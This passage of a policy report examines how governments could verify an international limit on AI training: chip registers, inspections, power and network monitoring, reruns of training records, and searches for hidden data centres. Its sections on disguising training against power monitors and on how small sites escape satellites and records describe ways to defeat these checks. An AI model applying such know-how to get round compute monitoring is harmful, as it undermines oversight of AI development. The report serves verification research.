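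Bernabei and colleagues reply that inspectors could collect very little information. For example, they could check whether a training run had passed a threshold without collecting the data used in it. A register of chip owners and locations would require even less information. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, and would review the controls periodically as technology changed. These exemptions would protect most people's privacy but would do less to protect large AI companies from commercial espionage.

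Bernabei and colleagues also note that leading AI companies have been willing to cooperate with the government, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international agency to verify the use of compute. Altman made that call before any government had proposed to stop OpenAI from training its next model.

Compensating chip owners could be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the world's 20 million AI chips would be worth around $600 billion. Compensation would cost much less if owners could keep their chips and run permitted work on them under supervision, but they might still sue over lost profits.

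One objection to controlling chips is that it would favour the countries that already have them. Bernabei and colleagues quote a French government commission's complaint that President Biden's 2023 order on AI helped reinforce "American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". For the same reason, countries with young AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia and South Korea, might resist a system led by the United States. Many developing countries want more computing power, so they would have little interest in an agency that only restricted it.

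A chip agency could make a ban fairer by providing access to shared data centres for medicine, science and other permitted uses, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as inspecting it. A ban would also be fairer than export controls because it would stop American companies from training larger models too. It would not remove the existing inequality, however, because people could keep using existing models, and American and Chinese companies made most of the best ones.

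Bernabei and colleagues think the main constraint is political, not technical, and they worry about how long negotiations would take. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, but the IAEA began work only in 1957. Governments could start a register of new chips before a treaty is agreed, because TSMC and the memory makers already keep production records. Governments could require those companies to preserve the records now, so that future inspectors would not have to reconstruct years of sales.

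## How could inspectors check what known chips are doing?

Inspectors can learn from a register that a building holds 10,000 AI chips, but not what those chips are computing. The same chips can run a permitted chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next, and the building looks the same from outside. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to determine what the chips have computed.

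Suppose the owner of a declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents says that it only runs existing models. If the chips average half their full speed, the data centre can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would use 7.7% of that, or 0.6% of a year's capacity. Inspectors have to account for enough of the chips' time that the remainder is too small for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Here that means more than 92% of a month's work or 99.4% of a year's.

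| Check | What it can establish | What it exposes | Usable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Which chips are present, and which are off | Size and layout of the site | Yes |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Whether staff are working on a forbidden project | Nearly everything, including trade secrets | Yes |
| Measuring power | Whether chips are probably training | Very little | Only in experiments |
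| Recording network traffic | Whether data left the site unrecorded | Very little | No, design only |
| Limiting connections | That groups of chips are not training one model together | Very little | Probably, with small changes to equipment |
| Rerunning a sample of the work | Whether the owner's records are true | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the computers that do the rerunning | Not against a determined state |
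| Mechanisms in the chip | Which programs the chip ran | Very little, if the chip is secure | Not against a determined state |

### Counting, sealing and watching

Inspectors would start by comparing serial numbers with the register. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model), suggests checking a random sample of chips this way and looking for tampering, because most physical attacks leave damage that is hard to hide. An owner who did not want foreign inspectors in the building could remove any parts that store sensitive data and send the sampled chips to a neutral site. Between visits, seals and cameras would help inspectors confirm that nobody had moved or swapped the chips.

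None of this reveals what a working chip is computing. But if inspectors disconnect a chip from its power supply and seal it, they know it is computing nothing. This check is cheap for inspectors but very expensive for the owner, who loses the use of the chips. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could question employees, examine equipment, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The commentary argues that companies could arrange this quickly because most already record employees' screens and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could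 use AI agents to search this material for possible violations.

Like evaluators embedded in a company, these inspectors would depend on records from the owner's systems, and a government that decided to cheat could order a company to leave things out of those records. The inspectors would therefore want some measurements that the owner cannot edit.

### Measuring power

During training, chips calculate at high power, slow down while they exchange results, and start again, about once a second. A chatbot's power use is less regular because requests arrive and finish at different times. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether inspectors could use this difference to recognise training.

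*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, memory use and power. It identified training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, without slowing the chips down or seeing any code or data. The detection rate fell to 43% against the most effective method of disguising training. The readings come from software that the owner controls, so inspectors could not rely on them against a hostile state.

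Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, monitored an Nvidia H200 from outside the chip by clamping a probe around its power cables. They made five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and performed 25 other tasks. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule aimed at one distinctive step in training. To use this method, inspectors would need to attach a probe to each monitored chip and probably keep people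 on site to protect the equipment.

Both experiments taught software to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead taught software to recognise the permitted work and flag everything else. In the final test, on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the typical delay in detection was three seconds. An alarm meant only that the chip had done something undeclared, so inspectors would still have to find out what.

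This method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could miss training if the recordings were faulty, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training. False alarms could also be a serious problem. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip, a rate that would mean about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips. One alarm is far too few to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean about 270 a day, enough to keep a team of inspectors busy.

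A power meter on the whole building would be simpler to install and guard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. With that much extra compute, a run of 10^24 FLOP in the example data centre would take four to nine days instead of two, giving inspectors more time to notice it. These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet confirmed them in a working data centre. Some industrial computing whose power use has a similar rhythm would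 also set off the alarm.

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so a limit on total energy should in principle limit total operations. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. A power reading is therefore compatible with a wide range of totals. Even if inspectors could confirm the number format of the declared work, hidden work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity could escape notice, and in the worst case the figure might be as high as 116%. (It can exceed 100% because a chip performs more operations per second in some formats than in others.)

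The worst case falls to 5.9% if inspectors also rerun the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and are right about what kind of work a cheat would hide. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and that the reruns barely help without one. They measured individual chips and do not claim that the percentages apply to a whole data centre. If the percentages did apply, a cheat using 41% of the example data centre's full speed could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and one using 5.9% could finish it in about 20. Power meters can therefore help enforce a compute limit as strict as MIRI's, but cannot enforce it alone.

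### Recording and limiting connections

A data centre communicates with the outside world through a fairly small number of cables, and inspectors could monitor all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a device that would calculate a hash of all the data passing through the cables. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. The inspectors could later pick a hash and require the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

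Each side would watch the other's equipment through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had built. The device records hashes and not content, so inspectors would learn very little about customers or trade secrets. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months, but they had only a design when they published in June.

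The device would show whether the results of undeclared work had left the building, but not whether the work had taken place. This is an important gap for a ban on superintelligence, because a dangerous system might do harm before anyone tried to copy it elsewhere. The device could also miss some transfers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a one-terabyte model could leave a data centre with 200,000 chips undetected in under three days, unless inspectors could reproduce the permitted models' outputs exactly.

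Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections inside the data centre. When many chips train a model together, they must share corrections to its weights after each batch of data. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes. A slow connection could therefore carry answers to users but would severely hinder ordinary training.

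Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. At half speed, 128 H100s would take six months to perform 10^24 FLOP, so one group could break MIRI's limit by itself. A group of 16 would need four years, but the largest models may not fit in its memory. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken this check.

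A more drastic option is to replace general AI chips with ones that can run models but not train them. MIRI's *Summary*, from March 2026, notes that companies already sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might still use them for it, so an agreement would need chips designed to prevent training.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

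Training is a calculation, so someone with the same starting point, data and settings can repeat it and should get almost the same result. Shavit proposed using this to check a developer's records without repeating the whole run, which would cost as much as the original. The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer commits to its records by giving the inspectors hashes of them. The records include the settings, the order of the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at regular intervals. Ideally, the developer commits to the settings and data before training begins.
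2. At random moments during training, built-in software on each chip copies the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of them where the developer cannot alter it.
3. The inspectors choose chips at random, read these hashes, and ask the developer which training run produced each one.
4. The developer brings the full records of those runs to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes from the first step.
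5. The inspectors pick segments of the training run at random, each from one checkpoint to the next. The cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training, and compares the result with the later one.
6. If the results match, the cluster uses the records to calculate the size of the run and reports whether it was legal. The inspectors never see the data or the weights.

To hide a forbidden training run, a developer would have to invent a different training history that led to the same weights. Shavit considers this plausibly very difficult but could not prove it, and other researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier version of the method. The developer would be taking a considerable risk, because it has to commit to its records without knowing which tests the inspectors will use.

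If inspectors rerun *n* pieces, each covering the same amount of computing, their chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same formula as for finding dummy chips in a data centre. Here *f* is the share of the example data centre's capacity that a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use.

| Period that the records cover | False share | Reruns for a 95% chance of picking a false piece |
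|---|---|---|
| One week | 33% | 8 |
| One month | 7.7% | 38 |
| One year | 0.63% | 471 |

If the owner divided a year's records into 100,000 pieces, 471 reruns would repeat less than 0.5% of the work. A trusted cluster of about 50 chips could do those reruns over the following year. But the table's figures hold only if a rerun always exposes a false piece. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many reruns. If the owner could make false records pass every time, inspectors could not catch them with any number of reruns.

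Exact repetition is also difficult because large systems add up numbers in slightly different orders each time, and the small differences in the results accumulate. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and accepting differences within a range that experiments have shown to be harmless. A wider range reduces false accusations but leaves more room for false records. Inference is easier to check. Cankaya and colleagues report that a model can already reproduce its answers exactly on the same hardware with the same settings, which would help inspectors test a claim that a data centre only runs existing models.

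The method would require a large inspectorate. Shavit estimated that catching training runs well above 10^25 FLOP, among 10 million chips worldwide, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. MIRI's limit is ten times lower, and the world now has about 20 million AI chips. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the same calculation gives about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors.

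### Mechanisms in or beside the chip

The random copies of weights in Shavit's procedure require chips that accept only approved built-in software. Some AI chips already have related security features, such as confidential computing, which is meant to hide data even from the machine's owner and to certify which program is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that mechanisms inside the chip could eventually give inspectors the most complete picture of its work, with the smallest margin of error.

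These features protect customers from ordinary hackers and dishonest hosting companies, but a state that owned the chips could take them apart in its own laboratories, with no time limit. It might also distrust the company that designed them, as China's internet regulator did with Nvidia's H20, and American officials would probably be as wary of a Huawei chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single technique could rule out deliberate flaws in a chip when the adversary is highly capable. Many existing chips might need to be replaced.

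Engineers could instead attach a separate secure processor to each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a team could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity still did not exist. Scher and Thiergart had assumed a serious effort to build the device, so this does not show that their estimate was wrong.

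A mechanism that can block forbidden work could also let whoever controls it shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### How long preparation would take

Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts, and grouped these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chip, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Inspectors would combine the sensor readings with reruns. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers argue that each layer could be enough on its own to check compliance if governments developed it fully, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

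If each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and the chances were independent, all six together would expose 98% of violations, and the three that rely on people would expose 88%. These figures are probably too high, because the layers can fail together. For example, a government that chose a small, loyal team for a secret project would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

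Baker and colleagues do not give a date for when the system could be ready. They think governments could set up the layers that rely on people with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how effective these would be. They expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's treaty, so even a complete version of their system might miss smaller violations.

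*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, judges that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing with today's tools but could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere it says "a few years". Its plan has two main parts. Engineers would install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, and the two sides would build a shared data centre that both had inspected, where computers could examine confidential records without revealing them. If governments started now and needed the full five years, the system would be ready at the end of 2031.

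That estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training efficiently over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the treaty must cover even secret military and intelligence uses of AI. An agreement that exempted military data centres could start sooner, but those data centres would be an obvious place to violate it.

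### Would simple methods do for now?

Some people think an agreement has to wait for years of hardware research. They expect governments to reject any inspection that exposes trade secrets or military work, and the tools that would protect those secrets are not yet secure against attacks by a state.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could already check what known chips are doing, provided governments accept the loss of secrecy. It plays down that loss, arguing that states can steal most AI companies' secrets anyway, through hacking, bribery or employees who change jobs. This is only partly convincing. Theft is slow and incomplete, and a company can make it harder, whereas a resident inspector would see nearly everything at once. The commentary also compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads, but those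 inspectors did not need to read design files or follow research.

No two governments have tried inspecting whole labs. The closest thing to a trial is METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which produced only a rough estimate of research speed even with the company's cooperation. A compute limit would be easier to check, but only if the logs had not been falsified.

Scher and Thiergart take a position between the two. They say that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments can also make up for weak checks by switching chips off. Suppose they want to prevent anyone from using unaccounted chip time in the example data centre to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, which would take about 64 chips working all year. If inspectors can account for 90% of the running chips' time, the owner can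 run only 640 chips and has to switch off the other 94% of the data centre. At 99%, the owner can run 6,400 chips, and at about 99.4%, all of them.

These figures apply to a single data centre in isolation. Unaccounted-for time in several data centres could add up to a forbidden run, so inspectors would also have to limit the connections between sites or keep even more chips switched off. The dispute over readiness is therefore largely about how much computing the world would give up while the technology improves. Governments that feared an imminent catastrophe could start with most large data centres off and inspectors in the rest. Chip owners would then have a strong commercial reason to pay for better monitoring, because each improvement would let them switch more chips back on.

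## Could a secret AI project be found?

Seals, power sensors and reruns work only on chips that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break a ban could train a model on chips it had not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

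As algorithms improve, developers may need less computing power to break a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten asked which enforcement task would become unmanageable first. Monitoring known chips would cost more because more data centres could break the rules, but inspectors would still check each chip the same way and could cut power to an entire data centre as a last resort. They could also still track new chips at the few factories that make them. A secret chip factory would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break the ban, but it would still be larger and easier to find than a data centre that broke the same limit.

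Small hidden data centres are harder to find than large ones because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the task that will fail first, and that it determines whether inspectors can verify a ban at all. Yet two of the eight plans they compare contain no measures for it.

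If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only need to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Any hidden stock could not grow and would slowly shrink as chips wore out. This would work only if smugglers were much less successful than they have been under American export controls.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Epoch AI's worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips at the end of 2025 is measured in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. It traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies using sales figures, company accounts and press reports, which was easier because the industry is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the total.

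Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a single group. Nearly 3.4 million belong to everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, this category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Most of these owners presumably have nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million with no known owner. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre.

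That limit would not hold if the cheat were a government that could take chips from a company under its control. Sales records would still show who had bought the chips, but not that they had moved. Outsiders can trace far more chips to an owner than to a location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centres holding about 15% of the world total. This figure dates from 2025, when Epoch AI's project covered only 13 large American sites, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

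By 3 December 2026, the located share had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79% (Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds the sites). But Epoch AI also estimates that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, the world would have had at least 40 million H100-equivalents by late 2026, more than 20 million of them at sites Epoch AI had not located. The unlocated capacity may therefore have grown even though its share fell.

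Even a tiny share of the world's chips matters under a strict ban. One per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough to fill twenty sites with 10,000 chips each. Any one site could break MIRI's limit within three days.

### Detection by size of site

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need for a forbidden run, again assuming that chips average half their full speed.

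| H100-equivalents | Power | Could outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, unless the owner hides it, which is difficult | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, by satellite, unless the owner hides it | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often, because it resembles a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 63 years |
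| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not from its appearance or power use; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 630 years |

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment may raise this number. In the paper itself, they say that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

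The number of chips a run needs also depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. A violator could break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP at a site far too small for satellites to recognise. Two of the plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including one by Aguirre, forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP. Completing such a run within a year would take about 63,000 H100-equivalents, which would be much harder to hide. A stricter limit gives more protection against dangerous systems but is harder to verify.

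### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres from above by the cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten set their threshold at 10 megawatts mainly because of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it gives off so much heat that it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with a tenth of the chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on supermarkets and offices.

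The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is weak. It comes from an image classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Large sites can also be hard to identify. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the amount of computing possible below 10 megawatts is rising.

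Images are most useful when researchers already know roughly where to look. Epoch AI found several Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper reported they were there, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project would try to avoid news reports and public permits. Searching a whole country without such leads is much harder, although software could examine far more images than people can.

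Inspectors have more time to find a secret project if it needs a new building. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, and free satellite images can show when builders clear the ground. Inspectors could also look through images from before the agreement, so a government would have needed to disguise a new site from the start. Satellite images are less helpful if the chips went into an existing building.

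Infrared cameras may reveal heat from a building that looks ordinary. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider these cameras particularly promising because chips produce heat that is difficult to mask, but they acknowledge that an owner could conceal both the building and its cooling. Infrared images are also little help in telling a small data centre from other buildings that give off heat. Aircraft and drones can take pictures from an angle and in more detail than satellites, but a country can close its airspace to them.

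### Electricity and sales records

AI data centres tend to draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern. If they checked only sites drawing at least 10 megawatts, they would have a fairly short list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size or larger worldwide, which is probably too low. The list would also include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. If the minimum were 1 megawatt, inspectors would also have to consider hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. At 0.1 megawatts, the United States alone has millions of customers whose load could look similar.

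Utility records are also of little use if a site generates its own power or the government controls the utility. An outside intelligence service might obtain the records secretly, but it would have to make sure that nobody had altered them.

Sales, customs and financial records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they went. Customs officials could notice a country importing far more chips than its declared data centres need. Epoch AI already uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. Banks could report unusual payments, as they do for suspected money laundering. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, which is hard to spend without attracting attention. A thousand would cost $31 million. A hundred would cost $3.1 million, which is an ordinary purchase for many companies.

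The records work best for chips that crossed a border or came from a large manufacturer. They would reveal much less about chips that a country made for itself. A buyer could also split an order among several companies, and investigators would then have to find out who controlled each company.

### Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers

Human sources can reveal a project that is too small for satellites to detect. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state cyber-espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which can spend years on one operation and combine hacking with recruiting insiders. The commentary is about stealing AI, but the same methods could help a government discover a secret project. A spy might also find out what the project had achieved, which satellite images would not show.

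Other kinds of intelligence gathering are less suited to a search. The heavy data traffic between chips during training stays inside the data centre, and a careful owner can minimise outside traffic. Vibration and sound sensors might detect cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion.

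Whistleblowers could include engineers, contractors or people who live near the project. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal protection and rewards like those under American securities law, which pay 10–30% of the penalties resulting from a report. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. A government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person, though inspectors could interview only people they knew about and could meet.

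The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the project and how long it lasts. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. A project with 500 people would then have a 92% chance of a leak within a year, while one with 50 people would have a 22% chance. If the smaller project lasted five years, its chance would rise to 71%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance per person. A government could lower it by choosing loyal staff, restricting their travel and threatening their families. If that reduced it to 0.05%, even the project with 500 people would have only a 22% chance of a leak within a year. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely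 hidden for well over a decade despite its enormous staff.

### When weak signals add up

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of imperfect methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could hold a secret data centre, and one does. Inspectors look for three signs: unusual cooling, a steady electricity load and suspicious purchases. Each sign appears at half of hidden data centres and at 1% of ordinary buildings.

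Any one sign would give inspectors about 1,000 false leads. If the signs are independent, about ten ordinary buildings would show a particular pair of them, and usually none would show all three. A building with all three signs would have about a 56% chance of being the secret site. But a hidden data centre would show all three only 12.5% of the time, so inspectors who waited for all three would usually miss it. It would show at least one sign 87.5% of the time, so inspectors would also need to follow up some weaker leads.

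Much of this benefit disappears if the signs have a common cause. If the same 1% of ordinary buildings showed all three, inspectors would still have 1,000 false leads. If one successful effort to hide the project removed all three signs, the chance of seeing at least one would fall from 87.5% to 50%.

Satellite images and power records can each work where the other fails, but they overlap more than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest by describing them as independent, because almost all the electricity a building uses ends up as heat. A supermarket with a lot of refrigeration could look suspicious in both. A purchase record and a report from an engineer have less in common, so together they may be stronger evidence than two measurements of the same cooling system. A government that protects a project can undermine even very different methods at once, since it may control the utility, the customs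 service, the banks and the police. It has much less control over foreign satellites, foreign manufacturers' records and spies.

Challenge inspections could settle some of the remaining doubts. Inspectors who entered a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would recognise it immediately, and the owner would struggle to empty the building at short notice. A hundred chips would be much easier to move before inspectors arrived. Governments would probably agree to visit ten suspicious buildings but not 1,000. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Refusing to admit inspectors would be suspicious, but it would not prove that the building contained AI chips.

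### Would a large secret project be noticed?

The most common objection to MIRI's draft treaty is that China or another country would sign it and cheat. MIRI's governance team replies that a serious project needs chips and skilled researchers, and that governments can monitor both. The team expects inspectors to locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. One team member guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, or 0.05–2.5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

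Tracking researchers could help reveal a secret AI project because few of them are critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in their companies. There is some precedent in the American nuclear industry, where two government inspectors work at each power plant. If several hundred leading researchers stopped publishing and left their usual jobs without explanation, foreign governments would probably notice.

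MIRI made this argument in 2025, assuming that people still did most AI research, and conceded that verification would be harder if AI systems took over that work. AI has since sped up research at Anthropic, so a secret project may need fewer experts than MIRI assumed, and it could recruit capable people who are not on anyone's list. Some useful research also needs very few chips.

Sceptics doubt that governments can follow a rival's progress in software. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The threat works only if each state can tell when its rival is getting close, and the commentary argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening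 of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers could see clearly how far and how fast their rivals had advanced.

MIRI agrees with much of this. Its *Refining MAIM* lists limits that states cannot monitor among the main flaws of the sabotage proposal. The treaty MIRI proposes would give inspectors access to chips, factories and companies, which deterrence alone would not, but only where they know to ask for it. They would still have to learn of a hidden project from images, records or people, and judging how capable its model has become would be harder than finding the building.

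The two sides disagree much less when they consider the same project. If a project used 100,000 H100-equivalents and 500 people for two years, in a country whose government wanted to stop it, its purchases, power use, construction and staff would all provide evidence for investigators, and MIRI is probably right that someone would notice. The sceptics are probably right that a project using 1,000 H100-equivalents and 20 people for a month under military protection could escape detection. That smaller project could still break MIRI's limit, but it might not be able to build anything dangerous.

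MIRI also expects that governments that feared extinction would accept very intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars to improve them. This spending would help most in finding large projects, but it could not guarantee that inspectors would find a small one. Governments would also have to decide how many false leads and how much intrusion into private life they could tolerate.

A separate estimate from the AI Futures Project supports a position between the two. *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement and does so competently, while the United States enforces its own policies well. Members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects, and the group describes its uncertainty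 as substantial.

That range, applied to the world total at the end of 2025, would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The lower amount could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over a day, and the higher amount in two hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about three years at the lower end and 12 weeks at the higher. An intelligence service would have a reasonable chance of uncovering the project in three years, but a much smaller chance in 12 weeks.

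## Would a limit on computing power hold as algorithms improve?

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. They improve the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the data it learns from. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

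size of an equally capable run today = size of the later run × *g*^*t*

Under MIRI's draft treaty, training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP could go ahead with approval, and the models they produced would keep getting better as algorithms improved. How long the limit remained useful would depend mainly on how fast that happened.

### How fast algorithms improve

MIRI assumes that *g* is about 3. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, which analyzed more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The researchers fitted equations relating prediction errors to the number of weights and the amount of training data, with an extra term for the year. They found that the compute needed for a given level of error halved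 about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Their confidence interval for the halving time is very wide, from 2 to 22 months, which means a yearly improvement of anywhere from 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

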